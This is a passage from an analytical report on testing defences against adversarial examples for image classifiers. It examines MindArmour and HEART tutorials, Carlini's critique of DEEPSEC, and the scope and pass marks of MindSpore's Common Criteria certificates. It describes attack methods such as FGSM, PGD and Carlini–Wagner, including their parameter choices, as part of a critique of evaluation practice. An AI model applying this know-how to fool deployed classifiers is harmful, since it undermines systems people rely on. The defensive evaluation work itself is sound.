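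Arithmetic can show whether the printed results could have come from the printed code. The accuracy multiplied by the number of images tested must give a whole number. The version 1.3 code tests 9,984 images, because it works in batches of 32 and drops the 16 left over. The accuracy of 85.6370% after the defence corresponds to 8,550 of these images, so it is consistent with the code.

The accuracies before the defence probably come from the early Chinese tutorial, which tested 96 images. They equal 95/96 and 5/96 and match the tutorial's figures to the last digit. The size of the perturbations and the structural similarity also match to six decimal places. The version 1.3 text repeats the tutorial's time of 0.003125 seconds per adversarial example, although its code no longer measures time. However, the tutorial loaded a ready-made network, whereas version 1.3 trains a new one. The "before"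 and "after" figures therefore almost certainly describe different networks and different numbers of images.

This does not change the overall conclusion much, because FGSM with such a large perturbation budget defeats most undefended digit classifiers. However, a user who runs the tutorial should not expect to get the printed results.

The early tutorial has a more serious inconsistency. Its output lists an accuracy of 52.2% on adversarial examples next to an error rate of 2.6% on the same examples, when the two should add up to 100%. The code calculated the error rate from predictions on unaltered images. MindSpore gave the correct error rate of 48% in the text, but a reader who copied the printed line would have reported a nearly perfect defence. The 52.2% doesn't fit the code either, because 50 correct answers on 96 images would give 52.1% and 51 would give 53.1%.

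The tutorial gives no results for PGD or any other attack on the defended network. It also reports no repeated runs, so a reader cannot tell how much the figures depend on chance. It covers only one small network and one dataset.

### A guide that attacks the defended model again

HEART, which builds on ART, has a guide to defences that partly avoids the replay fault. It uses a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, and 12 overhead images of things like buildings and oil tankers. For adversarial training, the guide first replays old PGD examples on the trained model and then makes new ones against it:

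| Model tested | Model attacked | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 33% (4 of 12) |
| Adversarially trained | Undefended | 58% (7 of 12) |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 33% (4 of 12) |

Clean accuracy was 75% each time. The whole apparent gain disappeared once the attack targeted the trained model.

This demonstrates the replay fault well but is weak evidence about adversarial training. The guide tests the defence on 12 images, so one image changes the result by eight points. It also trains the defence on those same images, although it warns of overfitting.

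The training may not have changed the model's weights. The code creates the optimiser, the component that updates the weights, before it copies the model. In PyTorch, the optimiser remains tied to the original model, so the copy's weights probably stayed the same. The copy's predictions could still have changed, because ResNet-18 also stores running averages of the data it processes and updates them without the optimiser. If the weights did stay the same, the model gained 25 points on the replayed examples despite learning almost nothing from the training.

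The guide tests its next three defences only by replaying examples made against an undefended model, without repeating the fresh attack. These defences are JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and defensive distillation, which trains a new model on the class probabilities of an old one. The robust accuracies of 58%, 67% and 42% in the guide's white-box tests therefore all come from replayed examples.

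Some of the labels are also wrong. The guide prints a clean accuracy of 58% for total variance minimisation, but the code never measures clean accuracy for this filter and prints the value for JPEG compression again. The robust accuracy is higher, at 67%, which is a sign of the error because it would be odd for an attack to improve a model's accuracy. For defensive distillation, the last pair of results is labelled "defended", but the code computes them with the undefended model.

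The guide's detector shows how the test-data fault can make a defence look better than it is. The code trains the detector on the 12 clean images and 12 PGD examples, then tests it on the same 24 images. It catches every adversarial example and raises no false alarms. It catches only 3 of 12 examples from a different attack, HopSkipJump.

The guide does directly attack its final defence, a certified defence that classifies narrow columns of the image separately and takes a vote. The code computes an adversarial patch, a visible square placed on the image, against the defended model, which then classifies nine of ten patched images correctly. This 90% is the model's accuracy under one attack and does not measure certified robustness.

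### DEEPSEC and its critique

These faults can also spoil a comparison of many defences. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) presented a platform for testing attacks and defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 16 attacks and 13 defences. According to the project page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, users can determine whether a defended model they plan to deploy resists current attacks.

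DEEPSEC's instructions follow the same order as MindArmour's tutorial. Users train ordinary models, generate adversarial examples from them, prepare the defended models and then test these on the stored examples. In May 2019, Carlini pointed out in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that this procedure could not measure white-box robustness, although the DEEPSEC paper claimed that it did. It measured only how well a defence withstands an attacker who never queries the defended model and uses only examples made for another model.

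Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC averaged a defence's accuracy over all the attacks, including attacks with different kinds of budget. The average therefore described accuracy against an attacker who limits the change to each pixel 50% of the time, the overall size of the change 45% of the time and the number of pixels changed 5% of the time, then picks an attack of that kind at random. No real attacker would do this. On CIFAR-10, a simple form of adversarial training had the best average, although direct attacks had shown it to be weaker than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

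Several attacks in DEEPSEC were also much weaker than they should have been. Carlini compared their success rates on MNIST with results from other implementations:

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Other implementation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's own, on the same model) |
| JSMA, which changes a limited number of pixels | 76% | 95% (the CleverHans library) |
| BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps | 75.6% | 100% (earlier research) |
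| PGD | 82.4% | 100% (earlier research) |

A weak attack makes every defence look better, so a tester should first check that the attack reaches its published success rate on an undefended model.

DEEPSEC's version of PGD training also differed from the original. It mixed unaltered images into training, used a smaller network and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. Carlini suggested these changes might explain why DEEPSEC's version performed worse than the simpler method. MindArmour's PGD class also mixes in unaltered images by default.

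Some of DEEPSEC's comparisons between attacks used different sets of examples. Against PGD training, a one-step attack called LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and its many-step version, ILLC, only 16.3%. But DEEPSEC tested each attack only on examples that had already fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defended model about 52 times, while ILLC, which appeared weaker, fooled it 163 times.

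DEEPSEC did not report how much its results varied between runs. When Carlini ran its FGSM attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that spread, two runs of the same attack would differ by more than ten points about three times in ten. Many of the differences between attacks in DEEPSEC's results could therefore be due to chance.

The budgets were often too large as well. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual value, and some of its other tests went as high as 0.6, enough to turn any picture grey. The MNIST results also included an attack that succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. An attacker with the larger budget can still make every change that the smaller one allows, so this result is a sign that the attack or the test isn't working properly.

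Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. According to Carlini, most of them offered 0% robustness against the best attacks known at the time. Carlini examined the code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. Carlini advised using the defence results only as evidence of how well adversarial examples transfer between models, and advised against testing defences with the platform until someone had confirmed that the rest of the code was correct.

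Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where the DEEPSEC paper appeared. Neither the project page nor the code's introductory page contains a reply. The introductory page mentions only that Ling and colleagues have "re-constructed" the code to make it easier to read and adapt. Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, an August 2024 record of the code repository, dates the last change to 21 May 2019 and lists 15 reported issues as still open. Anyone who finds a DEEPSEC score in a product's documentation should assume that the faults still apply.

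## Reading the scope of a certificate: MindSpore 1.2 and 1.9

Unlike a tutorial, a certificate means that an outside laboratory has checked the developer's claims, but those claims can be narrow, and the certificate contains little detail about them. Each of MindSpore's two certificates comes with two longer public documents, a 12-page certification report on the laboratory's work and Huawei's 42-page security target, which contains the claims. A buyer needs both documents, and Brown, who wrote the report for version 1.9, leaves the assumptions to the security target and advises customers to read it too. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) used almost the same wording two years earlier, so the two evaluations are easy to compare.

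| | MindSpore 1.2 | MindSpore 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of certificate | 4 April 2022 | 15 April 2024 |
| Expiry | 4 April 2027 | 15 April 2029 |
| Scheme | Dutch | Dutch |
| Certification body | TÜV Rheinland Nederland | TrustCB |
| Laboratory | SGS Brightsight, Delft | SGS Brightsight, Delft |
| Assurance level | EAL2+ | EAL4+ |
| Framework | MindSpore 1.2.0 | MindSpore 1.9.0 |
| Security library | MindArmour 1.2.1 | MindArmour 1.9.1 |
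| Visualisation tool | MindInsight 1.2.0 | MindInsight 1.9.0 |

### The exact version

TÜV Rheinland (2022) limits the MindSpore 1.2 certificate to one version and release in its evaluated configuration, and states that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. The first thing to check is therefore whether the installed version, release and configuration match those evaluated.

Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) gives a SHA-256 value for each package, a 64-character fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A user can compute the fingerprint of a downloaded package and compare it with the listed value.

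The check is worth making because a standard installer may fetch a different version. Safety CLI's *Mindarmour*, a package listing from December 2024, shows ten versions of the library, but not 1.2.1 or 1.9.1. It does include 1.9.0, but that version lacks the changes 1.9.1 made to two attack methods, and the certificate's scope includes attack methods.

All the 1.9.0 framework packages in the security target are for Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security fixes in June 2023, almost ten months before the certificate was issued. A customer therefore has to either run an unsupported version of Python or update and leave the scope of the certificate.

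The supported hardware is less clear. Huawei lists Windows 10 among the systems that can run 1.9, but the evaluated packages don't include a Windows version of the framework. Those for 1.2 did, so the mention of Windows is probably left over from the earlier document. For 1.2, SGS Brightsight tested one of several configurations, which Brown and colleagues considered representative because the components do not depend on the type of processor. Brown's report on 1.9 gives the software versions used in the test but not the hardware, so a customer who plans to train on Huawei's Ascend processors cannot tell whether the laboratory used one. Huawei says the choice of processor affects speed but not the security functions.

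### One threat to image models

Huawei defines a single threat, in the same words for both versions. An attacker alters a protected computer-vision model's input so that it "would look the same to a human viewer" but the model misclassifies it. This is close to the usual definition of an adversarial example. Huawei adds that some attacks may require knowledge of the model's parameters, so the threat includes white-box attacks.

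This definition excludes models for text, sound or network traffic, and arguably also changes a person would notice, such as a printed patch in the corner of a picture. Huawei mentions in the introduction to its requirements that attackers may also target the privacy of the training data or the secrecy of the model, but the requirements cover only accuracy.

Because MindSpore is a framework, Huawei also lets application developers leave the protection unused if they decide the threat is irrelevant to them. A product built with an evaluated version of MindSpore may therefore have no defence against adversarial examples. The certificate does not show whether it has one, so a buyer would have to ask the product's developer.

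Alongside the threat, Huawei sets a policy that MindSpore must be able to generate adversarial examples against "the original unprotected computer vision model". The certificate therefore supports the claim that MindArmour's attacks fool unprotected models. Anyone using MindArmour to test defences also needs to know whether the same attacks will find the errors that remain in a defended model, and the certificate gives no assurance of that.

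### Three assumptions about the customer

Huawei makes three assumptions about the customer's setting, which the laboratory takes as given:

| Assumption | What the customer has to do | Attacks left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted IT environment | Configure the computers securely and keep attackers from data stored on them or sent between them | Break-ins, theft or alteration of model files |
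| Trusted AI application | Use MindArmour properly, train on a trusted dataset and check the format of inputs | Poisoned training data, malformed inputs |
| No retraining in use | Keep the retraining functions switched off while the model is classifying inputs | Attacks that teach a model bad habits through the inputs it receives |

Suppose an online marketplace screens product photos with a model that MindArmour has retrained to resist attacks. Sellers can appeal rejections, and the marketplace adds successful appeals to its training data every night. An attacker who wins many dishonest appeals could gradually change what the model accepts. The marketplace would no longer have a trusted dataset, so the certificate would not cover its setup, even if it had installed exactly the right packages. Nightly retraining may also break the third assumption, but this is open to interpretation because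 Huawei rules out retraining "during inference time" without defining how separate retraining and inference must be.

The input check in the second assumption covers only the format, for instance whether an image has the right dimensions and its pixel values lie in the permitted range. An adversarial image normally passes because the attacker changes the pixel values without changing the format.

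The first assumption also means that a white-box attacker cannot get the model's parameters by breaking into the computers. But many developers publish their models or ship them inside a phone app, so an attacker can study the parameters without breaking into anything. Huawei's threat definition includes such an attacker, so the assumption is not a reason to test only black-box attacks.

Brown states that the customer's environment must fulfil whatever the product does not cover. Another sentence in the same report, that the evaluation revealed no threats "that are not countered by the evaluated security functions", could give the opposite impression. Data poisoning is a threat to an image classifier, and neither of the two evaluated functions counters it, so the sentence makes sense only within the limits that the security target sets.

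### Two functions

The certificates cover two security functions, which are generating adversarial examples and hardening models against them. They are the middle two steps in the life of a model:

| Step | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Train an ordinary model | No |
| Generate adversarial examples against it | Yes |
| Retrain it to resist adversarial examples | Yes |
| Run a model in an application | No |

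The threat arises when a model is in use, and the laboratory did test how hardened models classify altered images. The last row refers to the applications that customers build around such models and the ordinary use of MindSpore to run them, which the laboratory did not evaluate.

Huawei lists MindInsight, the visualisation tool, as a component of the evaluated product and gives its fingerprint, but elsewhere in the same document calls it a supporting tool that is out of scope. It does not appear in any requirement. Huawei also excludes from the scope the robustness and privacy metrics that MindSpore can calculate for judging other people's models. A supplier who quotes a MindArmour robustness score therefore cannot cite the certificate as evidence that the score is reliable.

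The certificate also does not apply to any model. Huawei describes the focus as attacking and hardening models in general, "not the individual models themselves". A company that hardens a medical image classifier with MindSpore 1.9 can truthfully say it used an evaluated toolkit, but calling the classifier certified would be wrong because SGS Brightsight has never evaluated it.

### The covered defences

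MindArmour 1.9 ships five classes for adversarial training and six detectors. Comparing this inventory with the requirements in the security target gives a much shorter list:

| Part of the product | Requirement in the 1.9 security target |
|---|---|
| NaturalAdversarialDefense (FGSM training) | Yes, for two networks |
| ProjectedAdversarialDefense (PGD training) | Yes, for two networks |
| AdversarialDefense, AdversarialDefenseWithAttacks, EnsembleAdversarialDefense | None |
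| All six detectors | None |
| Eleven attack methods | Yes, each for one or two networks |
| Fuzz testing, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave | None |
| Privacy-preserving training and tests for privacy leaks | None |

The two networks are LeNet-5, on handwritten digits, and ResNet-50, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Because ProjectedAdversarialDefense builds on AdversarialDefenseWithAttacks, tests of the first also run code in the second. But if a user gives AdversarialDefenseWithAttacks a different list of attacks, Huawei has set no requirement for the resulting defence.

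The last two rows of the table show why a product's description is a poor guide to what a laboratory has evaluated. Huawei's security target covers fuzz testing and privacy over several pages, with diagrams, because these functions belong to MindArmour. Only the chapter on security requirements shows which functions MindSpore has to demonstrate.

Of the library's eleven attack methods, five are white-box, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and six are black-box. For the defences, Huawei mentions only FGSM and PGD, each paired with the form of training that uses it. A hardened model could therefore do badly against the library's other nine attacks without failing any requirement.

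The security target also almost certainly misnames the module that provides the defences. In a summary near the end of how the product meets each requirement, Huawei credits them to the "Adversarial Examples Detection Module", which could suggest that the certificate covers detectors. But the next sentence describes a module that adds small disturbances to samples and makes the network adapt to them, which is adversarial training. Elsewhere in the document, Huawei lists detection and model defence as separate parts of MindArmour. The sentence with the wrong name also appears in the 1.2 security target, so it went through two evaluations. Where the summary and the requirements conflict, the requirements are the better guide, because the laboratory tests the product against them.

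### Requirements that Huawei wrote itself

The Common Criteria catalogue had no suitable requirements for attacks on neural networks, so Huawei created a class called "Artificial Intelligence" with one requirement for attacks and one for defences. Both are templates with blanks. The developer fills in the blanks, which for the defences gives the following:

| Blank in the template | Huawei's entry |
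|---|---|
| Defence technique | FGSM training or PGD training |
| Networks | LeNet-5 and ResNet-50 |
| What the user must have | A trained model and labelled samples |
| Accuracy to maintain | Separate figures for each defence and network |

The template sets no minimum accuracy, budget or attack strength. Another developer could fill in the same wording with much stricter or much weaker entries and get a certificate that looks the same from the outside.

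For some types of product, customers or public authorities have written a standard set of requirements, called a protection profile. With one, buyers don't have to judge each developer's own choice of requirements. Huawei does not claim conformance to a protection profile in either security target.

A certification report normally uses the phrase "Part 2 extended" when a developer has written some of its own requirements instead of taking them all from the catalogue, Part 2. Brown gives this label to 1.9, but Brown and colleagues labelled 1.2 "Part 2 conformant", which would mean that all its requirements came from the catalogue. This looks like a mistake, because Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) claims "Part 2 extended" and contains the same developer-written requirements. A buyer who read only the 1.2 report would not have learned that Huawei had written some of the requirements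 itself.

### What changed between EAL2 and EAL4

The laboratory examined the product more thoroughly for EAL4+ than for EAL2+, but the product's security claims barely changed, so the higher level does not imply a large gain in protection.

| | 1.2 at EAL2+ | 1.9 at EAL4+ |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Not required | Available to the laboratory |
| Design documents | Basic | More detailed |
| Security of development sites | Not required | Part of the evaluation |
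| Ability of the assumed attacker | Basic | Enhanced-basic |
| Procedures for reporting flaws | Part of the evaluation | Part of the evaluation |
| Threat, assumptions and functions | One, three and two | The same |
| Covered defences and their required accuracy | FGSM and PGD training | The same, with the same figures |

The additions have some value because a laboratory with the source code can check whether a function does what the design describes. Anyone can read MindSpore's code, but a customer can't assume that someone has read it carefully. At EAL4, doing so is part of the laboratory's job. Such a reading can find faults like those in several of the detectors, whose code behaves differently from its description. No requirement covers the detectors, though, so those faults could remain without affecting the certification result.

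Checks on development sites address a different danger, such as an intruder slipping malicious code into a package before release. For these checks, Brown reports "extensive reuse" of earlier work in the form of three site audit reports. Such reuse is normal and avoids repeating an audit for every product from the same offices. This part of the step to EAL4 therefore drew largely on existing results, whereas the 1.2 evaluation reused none.

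Neither certification report explains how the laboratory interpreted the more able attacker, which for adversarial examples could mean one with a better attack algorithm, more steps or knowledge of the defence. Both reports describe the penetration test in identical words and give the same total effort of six weeks. The wording may be standard and hide real differences, but the public documents contain no evidence of a tougher attack on the 1.9 defences.

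The figures for the defences also stayed the same. Huawei gives the accuracy after hardening on unaltered and on adversarial images for each combination of defence and network, and all eight figures are identical to four decimal places in the two security targets. Adversarial training involves random choices, so eight new measurements would be unlikely to match. Huawei's change history also suggests that the defences were not measured again, since its November 2023 entry records new test results only for the part on black-box attacks. Three results in that part differ from those for 1.2, by at most about one percentage point.

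The laboratory still tested the 1.9 defences, and Brown reports that the tests produced the expected results. But the standard the defences had to meet came from measurements for the earlier certificate, and Huawei did not have to raise that standard for the higher level.

International recognition is another reason not to put too much weight on the EAL number. According to Brown, countries in the worldwide recognition arrangement accept each other's certificates up to EAL2 plus the checks on flaw reporting. A European agreement covers components up to EAL4. An authority outside Europe that accepts the 1.9 certificate under the worldwide arrangement therefore need not recognise the checks that distinguish it from the 1.2 certificate.

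### What the laboratory did

Huawei wrote test cases, and scripts to run them, for each requirement and for the programming interfaces through which developers use the security functions. The laboratory, SGS Brightsight, repeated all the tests. This is a solid check that Huawei's results are reproducible on the evaluated version, but it cannot correct a weakness in a test's design, because the laboratory would repeat that too.

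The laboratory then added its own tests. It confirmed the product's version and tested other AI models with adversarial examples that MindSpore had generated. The adversarial-example tests concern the attack function, so they do not measure how well a hardened model resists attack.

The penetration test is the part of the evaluation that bears on the defences. According to Brown, the laboratory tested hardened models "against adversarial samples created by other AI frameworks". This was sensible, because a laboratory that used only MindArmour's attacks would have relied on Huawei's code for both attack and defence. Total test effort was six weeks, all of it on logical tests (tests of the software without physical tampering). The laboratory found no exploitable vulnerability in either version.

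That result is weaker than it sounds because the requirements allow a hardened model to misclassify some adversarial images. The laboratory may have fooled the models many times and still have had nothing to report.

The other reason is that the phrase "created by other AI frameworks" fits two different tests. In the first, the tester connects an attack tool to the hardened MindSpore model and computes new adversarial examples from its gradients. In the second, the tester makes adversarial examples against a separate model, such as one in PyTorch, saves the images and replays them on the hardened model. The second test is simpler because it avoids moving a model from one framework to another. It is also far easier for the defence to pass, as Mądry and colleagues showed.

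The answer is presumably in the evaluation technical report, which is confidential. Neither public report names the frameworks, the attacks, the budgets or the number of images, or gives the accuracy that the hardened models reached. It is also impossible to know whether any attack was adaptive. A customer with enough influence could put these questions to Huawei:

- Did the laboratory compute adversarial examples against the hardened models themselves, or replay examples from other models?
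- Which attacks did it use, with what budgets and how many steps?
- Did it change any attack to suit the defence?
- What was the lowest accuracy it measured, and on how many images?

Good answers would make the certificate much more informative. Without them, a cautious reader should assume that the laboratory replayed existing examples, because that is the weakest test that fits the description.

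### Huawei's announcement

MindSpore announced the first certificate under the headline "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+". The text presents it as the first Common Criteria certificate for any AI framework and as global recognition of MindSpore's achievements in information security. It gives no version number and does not describe the threat or the assumptions. Instead, it lists what MindSpore offers for trustworthy AI, and most of the list has no counterpart in the requirements for 1.2:

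| Capability in the announcement | Requirement in the 1.2 security target |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, for the FGSM and PGD forms |
| Adversarial evaluation | Partly, for generating adversarial examples |
| Robustness evaluation | None; Huawei puts robustness metrics out of scope |
| Model encryption | None |
| Privacy assessment and privacy-preserving training | None |
| Federated learning, which trains a model without collecting the data in one place | None |
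| Explainability | None |

The announcement does not claim that SGS Brightsight evaluated all of these, but a reader who sees the list beneath that headline could easily think it did. "Trustworthy" is MindSpore's own description of the framework, and neither the laboratory nor TÜV Rheinland assessed that description.

Huawei's general statements about assurance levels can lead to the same misunderstanding. When announcing a certificate for a storage product, Huawei (2025) described an EAL as giving assurance on a product's "security, reliability, and privacy protection". The privacy claim would be wrong for MindSpore, because its security targets contain no privacy requirement for the assurance to cover.

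According to its announcement, MindSpore worked with SGS Brightsight during the evaluation to set the security objectives for AI frameworks, which MindSpore hopes will serve as a standard for future evaluations. Some cooperation is understandable, since no one had evaluated such a product before and there was no protection profile to follow. But it means that the laboratory helped define the objectives against which it then judged the product. The certification body oversaw the work, though the announcement does not explain who proposed what. Buyers therefore have more reason to examine the objectives independently. The most important one is "high image classification accuracy" under attack, and only the figures in the requirements show how high that is.

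Zhang Kaifan, chief operating officer in Asia of the laboratory, SGS Brightsight, made a more careful statement than the headline. Zhang said in the announcement that the definition of AI products and their security functions had not yet been settled, and that the project had proved that AI frameworks can be certified.

### Status in 2026 and the date for reassessment

Both certificates are still formally valid. *Huawei MindSpore 1.9*, a page on the certificate-tracking website sec-certs, listed the newer one as active in September 2026. The site's *Huawei MindSpore 1.2* page listed the older one, which expires in April 2027, as active in August 2026. An active certificate has not expired or been withdrawn, but the defences may not have been tested again since the certificate's date.

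The pages also show no maintenance updates, which a certification body can issue to extend a certificate to a slightly changed version of a product. The certificates therefore still cover only versions 1.2 and 1.9. By May 2026, MindSpore had release notes for version 2.9.0, and another set of notes lists 2.11.0 as the version for the third quarter of 2026. MindSpore describes 2.0 as the current version of its security library, now called MindSpore Armour. Anyone who installs the latest packages today gets adversarial training and detectors that neither certificate covers.

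The MindSpore 1.9 certificate covered an outdated version of MindArmour from the day it was issued. Safety CLI dates MindArmour 2.0.0 to 24 April 2023, almost a year before TrustCB certified a product containing version 1.9.1. Some delay is hard to avoid because evaluations take time. Huawei began adapting the security target for MindSpore 1.9 in July 2022, 21 months before the certificate was issued.

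Both certification reports advise customers to set their own date for a reassessment and to request it from the sponsor, Huawei. The expiry date is a poor substitute because a new attack could make the results obsolete at any time in the five years. A fixed review date, perhaps once a year, would be more sensible, and the customer could bring it forward if someone publishes a stronger attack on adversarially trained models or if the customer changes either package. A customer who has moved to MindSpore 2 needs an evaluation of that version, since a reassessment of 1.9 would not cover it.

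## Reading the pass marks: the accuracy a certified defence must reach

In the security objectives for MindSpore 1.9, Huawei promises "high image classification accuracy" under attack. In the hardest of the four defence tests, a ResNet50 network hardened with PGD training has to classify CIFAR-10 photographs altered by PGD. To pass, its accuracy must be above 34.84%, which is 80% of the accuracy Huawei itself measured.

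### The two requirement families

Huawei's attack template is coded FAI_DLA.1 and its defence template FAI_DLD.1. FAI stands for the artificial-intelligence class, and DLA and DLD for its two families, deep-learning attacks and deep-learning defences. The attack template follows the same pattern as the defence template, with blanks for the attack, the networks, what the attacker must know and how far the model's accuracy falls.

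Huawei uses FAI_DLA.1 once for white-box attacks and once for black-box attacks. A white-box attacker must know the model's parameters and roughly what loss function it uses, while a black-box attacker must be able to obtain the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Some of the listed attacks need even less access. HopSkipJump, for example, uses only the predicted labels, according to MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks*.

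The defence template lets a developer enter "any necessary technique" instead of naming a defence. Huawei named its defences, but a buyer who finds this template in another product's security target should check that the developer did too.

How strong either requirement is depends on the blank for accuracy, which Huawei filled with test settings, measured accuracies and pass marks. A security target must also explain why its requirements achieve its objectives. Huawei's only explanation of why these figures amount to "high" accuracy is the phrase "Direct coverage".

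### The pass mark for defences

For each defence test, Huawei started with a trained network, attacked it, trained it with the defence for five epochs and measured its accuracy again. The pass mark is

pass mark = 0.8 × accuracy measured after the defence

The product has to beat two such marks, one on unaltered images and one under attack. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Training and attack | Network, data | Budget | Clean accuracy after defence | Pass mark | Under attack, before defence | Under attack, after defence | Pass mark |
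|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | LeNet5, MNIST | 0.2 | 98.35 | 78.68 | 37.66 | 93.51 | 74.81 |
| FGSM | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 85.62 | 68.45 | 15.98 | 60.41 | 48.33 |
| PGD, 5 steps | LeNet5, MNIST | 0.2 | 97.86 | 78.29 | 11.52 | 93.93 | 75.14 |
| PGD, 5 steps | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.49 | 66.79 | 0.00 | 43.55 | 34.84 |

Before the defence, LeNet5 classified 98.73% of unaltered images correctly and ResNet50 94.93%. The pass marks match the formula except in the second row, where 80% of 85.62 should be 68.50, not 68.45.

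Suppose the laboratory repeats the last test and measures 80% accuracy on unaltered images and 36% under attack. The product passes, although the network misclassifies nearly two in three images under attack. If the laboratory measures 66% on unaltered images and 50% under attack, the product fails because its accuracy on unaltered images is too low. For comparison, random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and the defended network of Mądry and colleagues reached 50.0% under seven-step PGD with the same budget.

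The 80% rule is loosest where the defence did best. After PGD training, LeNet5 misread 6.07% of the attacked digits, but the product could misread almost 25%, about four times as many, and still pass. On unaltered digits, the FGSM-trained LeNet5 had an error rate of 1.65%, but the product would still pass with 21%, which is too high for practical use.

### A mark that depends on the developer's own result

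The pass marks are based on the accuracy the developer measured rather than on what customers need, so a poor defence gets a low mark. If a defence left LeNet5 unchanged, the network would still classify 37.66% of images correctly under FGSM. The formula would then set the pass mark at 30.13%, and the defence would pass despite having no effect.

Huawei's four actual pass marks are all far above the undefended network's accuracy, so its product cannot pass without a real improvement against the listed attack. But this follows from the accuracies Huawei happened to measure, and the formula would not guarantee it for another product.

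The formula also makes it hard to compare suppliers. Suppose two companies ship the same defence. One tests it with a weak attack, measures 60% accuracy and gets a pass mark of 48%. The other uses a strong attack, measures 40% and gets a pass mark of 32%. The first product looks better only because its developer tested it less thoroughly.

### The pass mark for attacks

MindArmour's attacks have to lower the accuracy of an undefended network. If x is the accuracy that Huawei measured after an attack, written as a fraction, the attack counts as "effective" when a repeat of the test gives an accuracy below

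threshold = x + 0.2 × (1 − x)

Here 1 − x is the error rate under attack. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − threshold = 0.8 × (1 − x)

so the attack must produce more than 80% of the error rate that Huawei measured. This is the same tolerance as for the defences, applied to wrong answers instead of right ones. Even an attack that left no image correctly classified in Huawei's test may leave almost 20% in the repeat.

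The table gives the measured accuracy and the threshold in per cent for all eleven attacks. The first five are white-box attacks.

| Attack | How it works | LeNet5 | ResNet50 | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step | 37.66 / 50.13 | 15.98 / 32.78 | 0.2; 8/255 |
| PGD | Five gradient steps | 11.52 / 29.21 | 0.00 / 20.00 | 0.2; 8/255 |
| JSMA | Changes the most influential pixels | 14.50 / 31.60 | – | None |
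| Carlini–Wagner | Searches for a small change that works | 0.00 / 20.00 | 64.38 / 71.50 | None |
| DeepFool | Moves the image across the nearest class boundary | 30.81 / 44.65 | 20.47 / 36.38 | None |
| Genetic | Breeds and mutates altered images | 10.68 / 28.54 | – | None |
| PSO | Particle swarm search | 7.86 / 26.29 | 23.60 / 38.88 | None |
| HopSkipJump | Follows the class boundary using labels | 11.25 / 29.00 | – | None |
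| Natural evolution strategy | Estimates gradients from queries | 11.44 / 29.15 | – | 0.5 |
| Pointwise | Restores the pixels of a noisy image one by one | 7.28 / 25.83 | 8.13 / 26.50 | None |
| Salt and pepper | Adds random black and white pixels | 3.18 / 22.54 | 9.62 / 27.69 | None |

Like the defence rule, this one has no minimum. It also counts mistakes that the network makes anyway as the attack's. An attack that returned every image unaltered would leave ResNet50's accuracy at 94.93%. The threshold would then be 95.94%, so the attack would count as effective.

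### An attack that fails on most images

The Carlini–Wagner attack leaves the undefended ResNet50 at 64.38% accuracy, so it fools the network on only about a third of the images that the network had classified correctly. With a threshold of 71.5%, the attack would still count as effective if it fooled the network on only a quarter of them.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), who invented the attack, got very different results in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where it succeeded on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images they tested. Their task was harder than lowering accuracy, because they had to make the network give a particular wrong answer chosen in advance rather than any wrong answer.

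ResNet50 is not unusually robust either. In Huawei's table, PGD reduces the same network's accuracy to 0.00% with a budget of 8/255. Assuming both tests used the same images, every image has an adversarial example within that budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget and could in principle have found one for each image, so the fault must be in the attack's code, its settings or its connection to the network.

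Huawei gives no explanation, and the following possible causes are inferences. The attack looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, f, is positive as long as the network still gives the right answer, and the constant c sets its weight. If c is too small, the attack stays close to the original image and fails. In a test on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always did with c above 1. The code of Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, includes a warning that adversarial images are hard to get unless users raise c to about 1.

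A shorter search could be one cause, but this explanation is weak. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, while MindArmour defaults to five values with 1,000 steps each, a fortieth as many steps in total. Huawei states only the learning rate, 0.005, which is also the default, so the other settings were probably defaults too. However, MindArmour starts with c at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after each failure, so five attempts take it to 100. Carlini and Wagner also found that 1,000 steps were usually enough to come close to the best result.

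A more likely cause is that the attack received the wrong kind of output from the network. The original attack uses logits, the network's output before softmax turns it into probabilities. A comment in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* also describes the input as the output before softmax, though it comes from a later release than the certified one. But the documentation's example attacks a network that ends in softmax. When such a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, small changes to the image barely affect the probabilities, and the attack has almost no gradient to follow. With one objective based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner needed an average c of about a million. When they applied the objective that MindArmour uses to probabilities instead of logits, their success rate on digits fell to between 18% and 80%, depending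 on how hard the target class was to reach.

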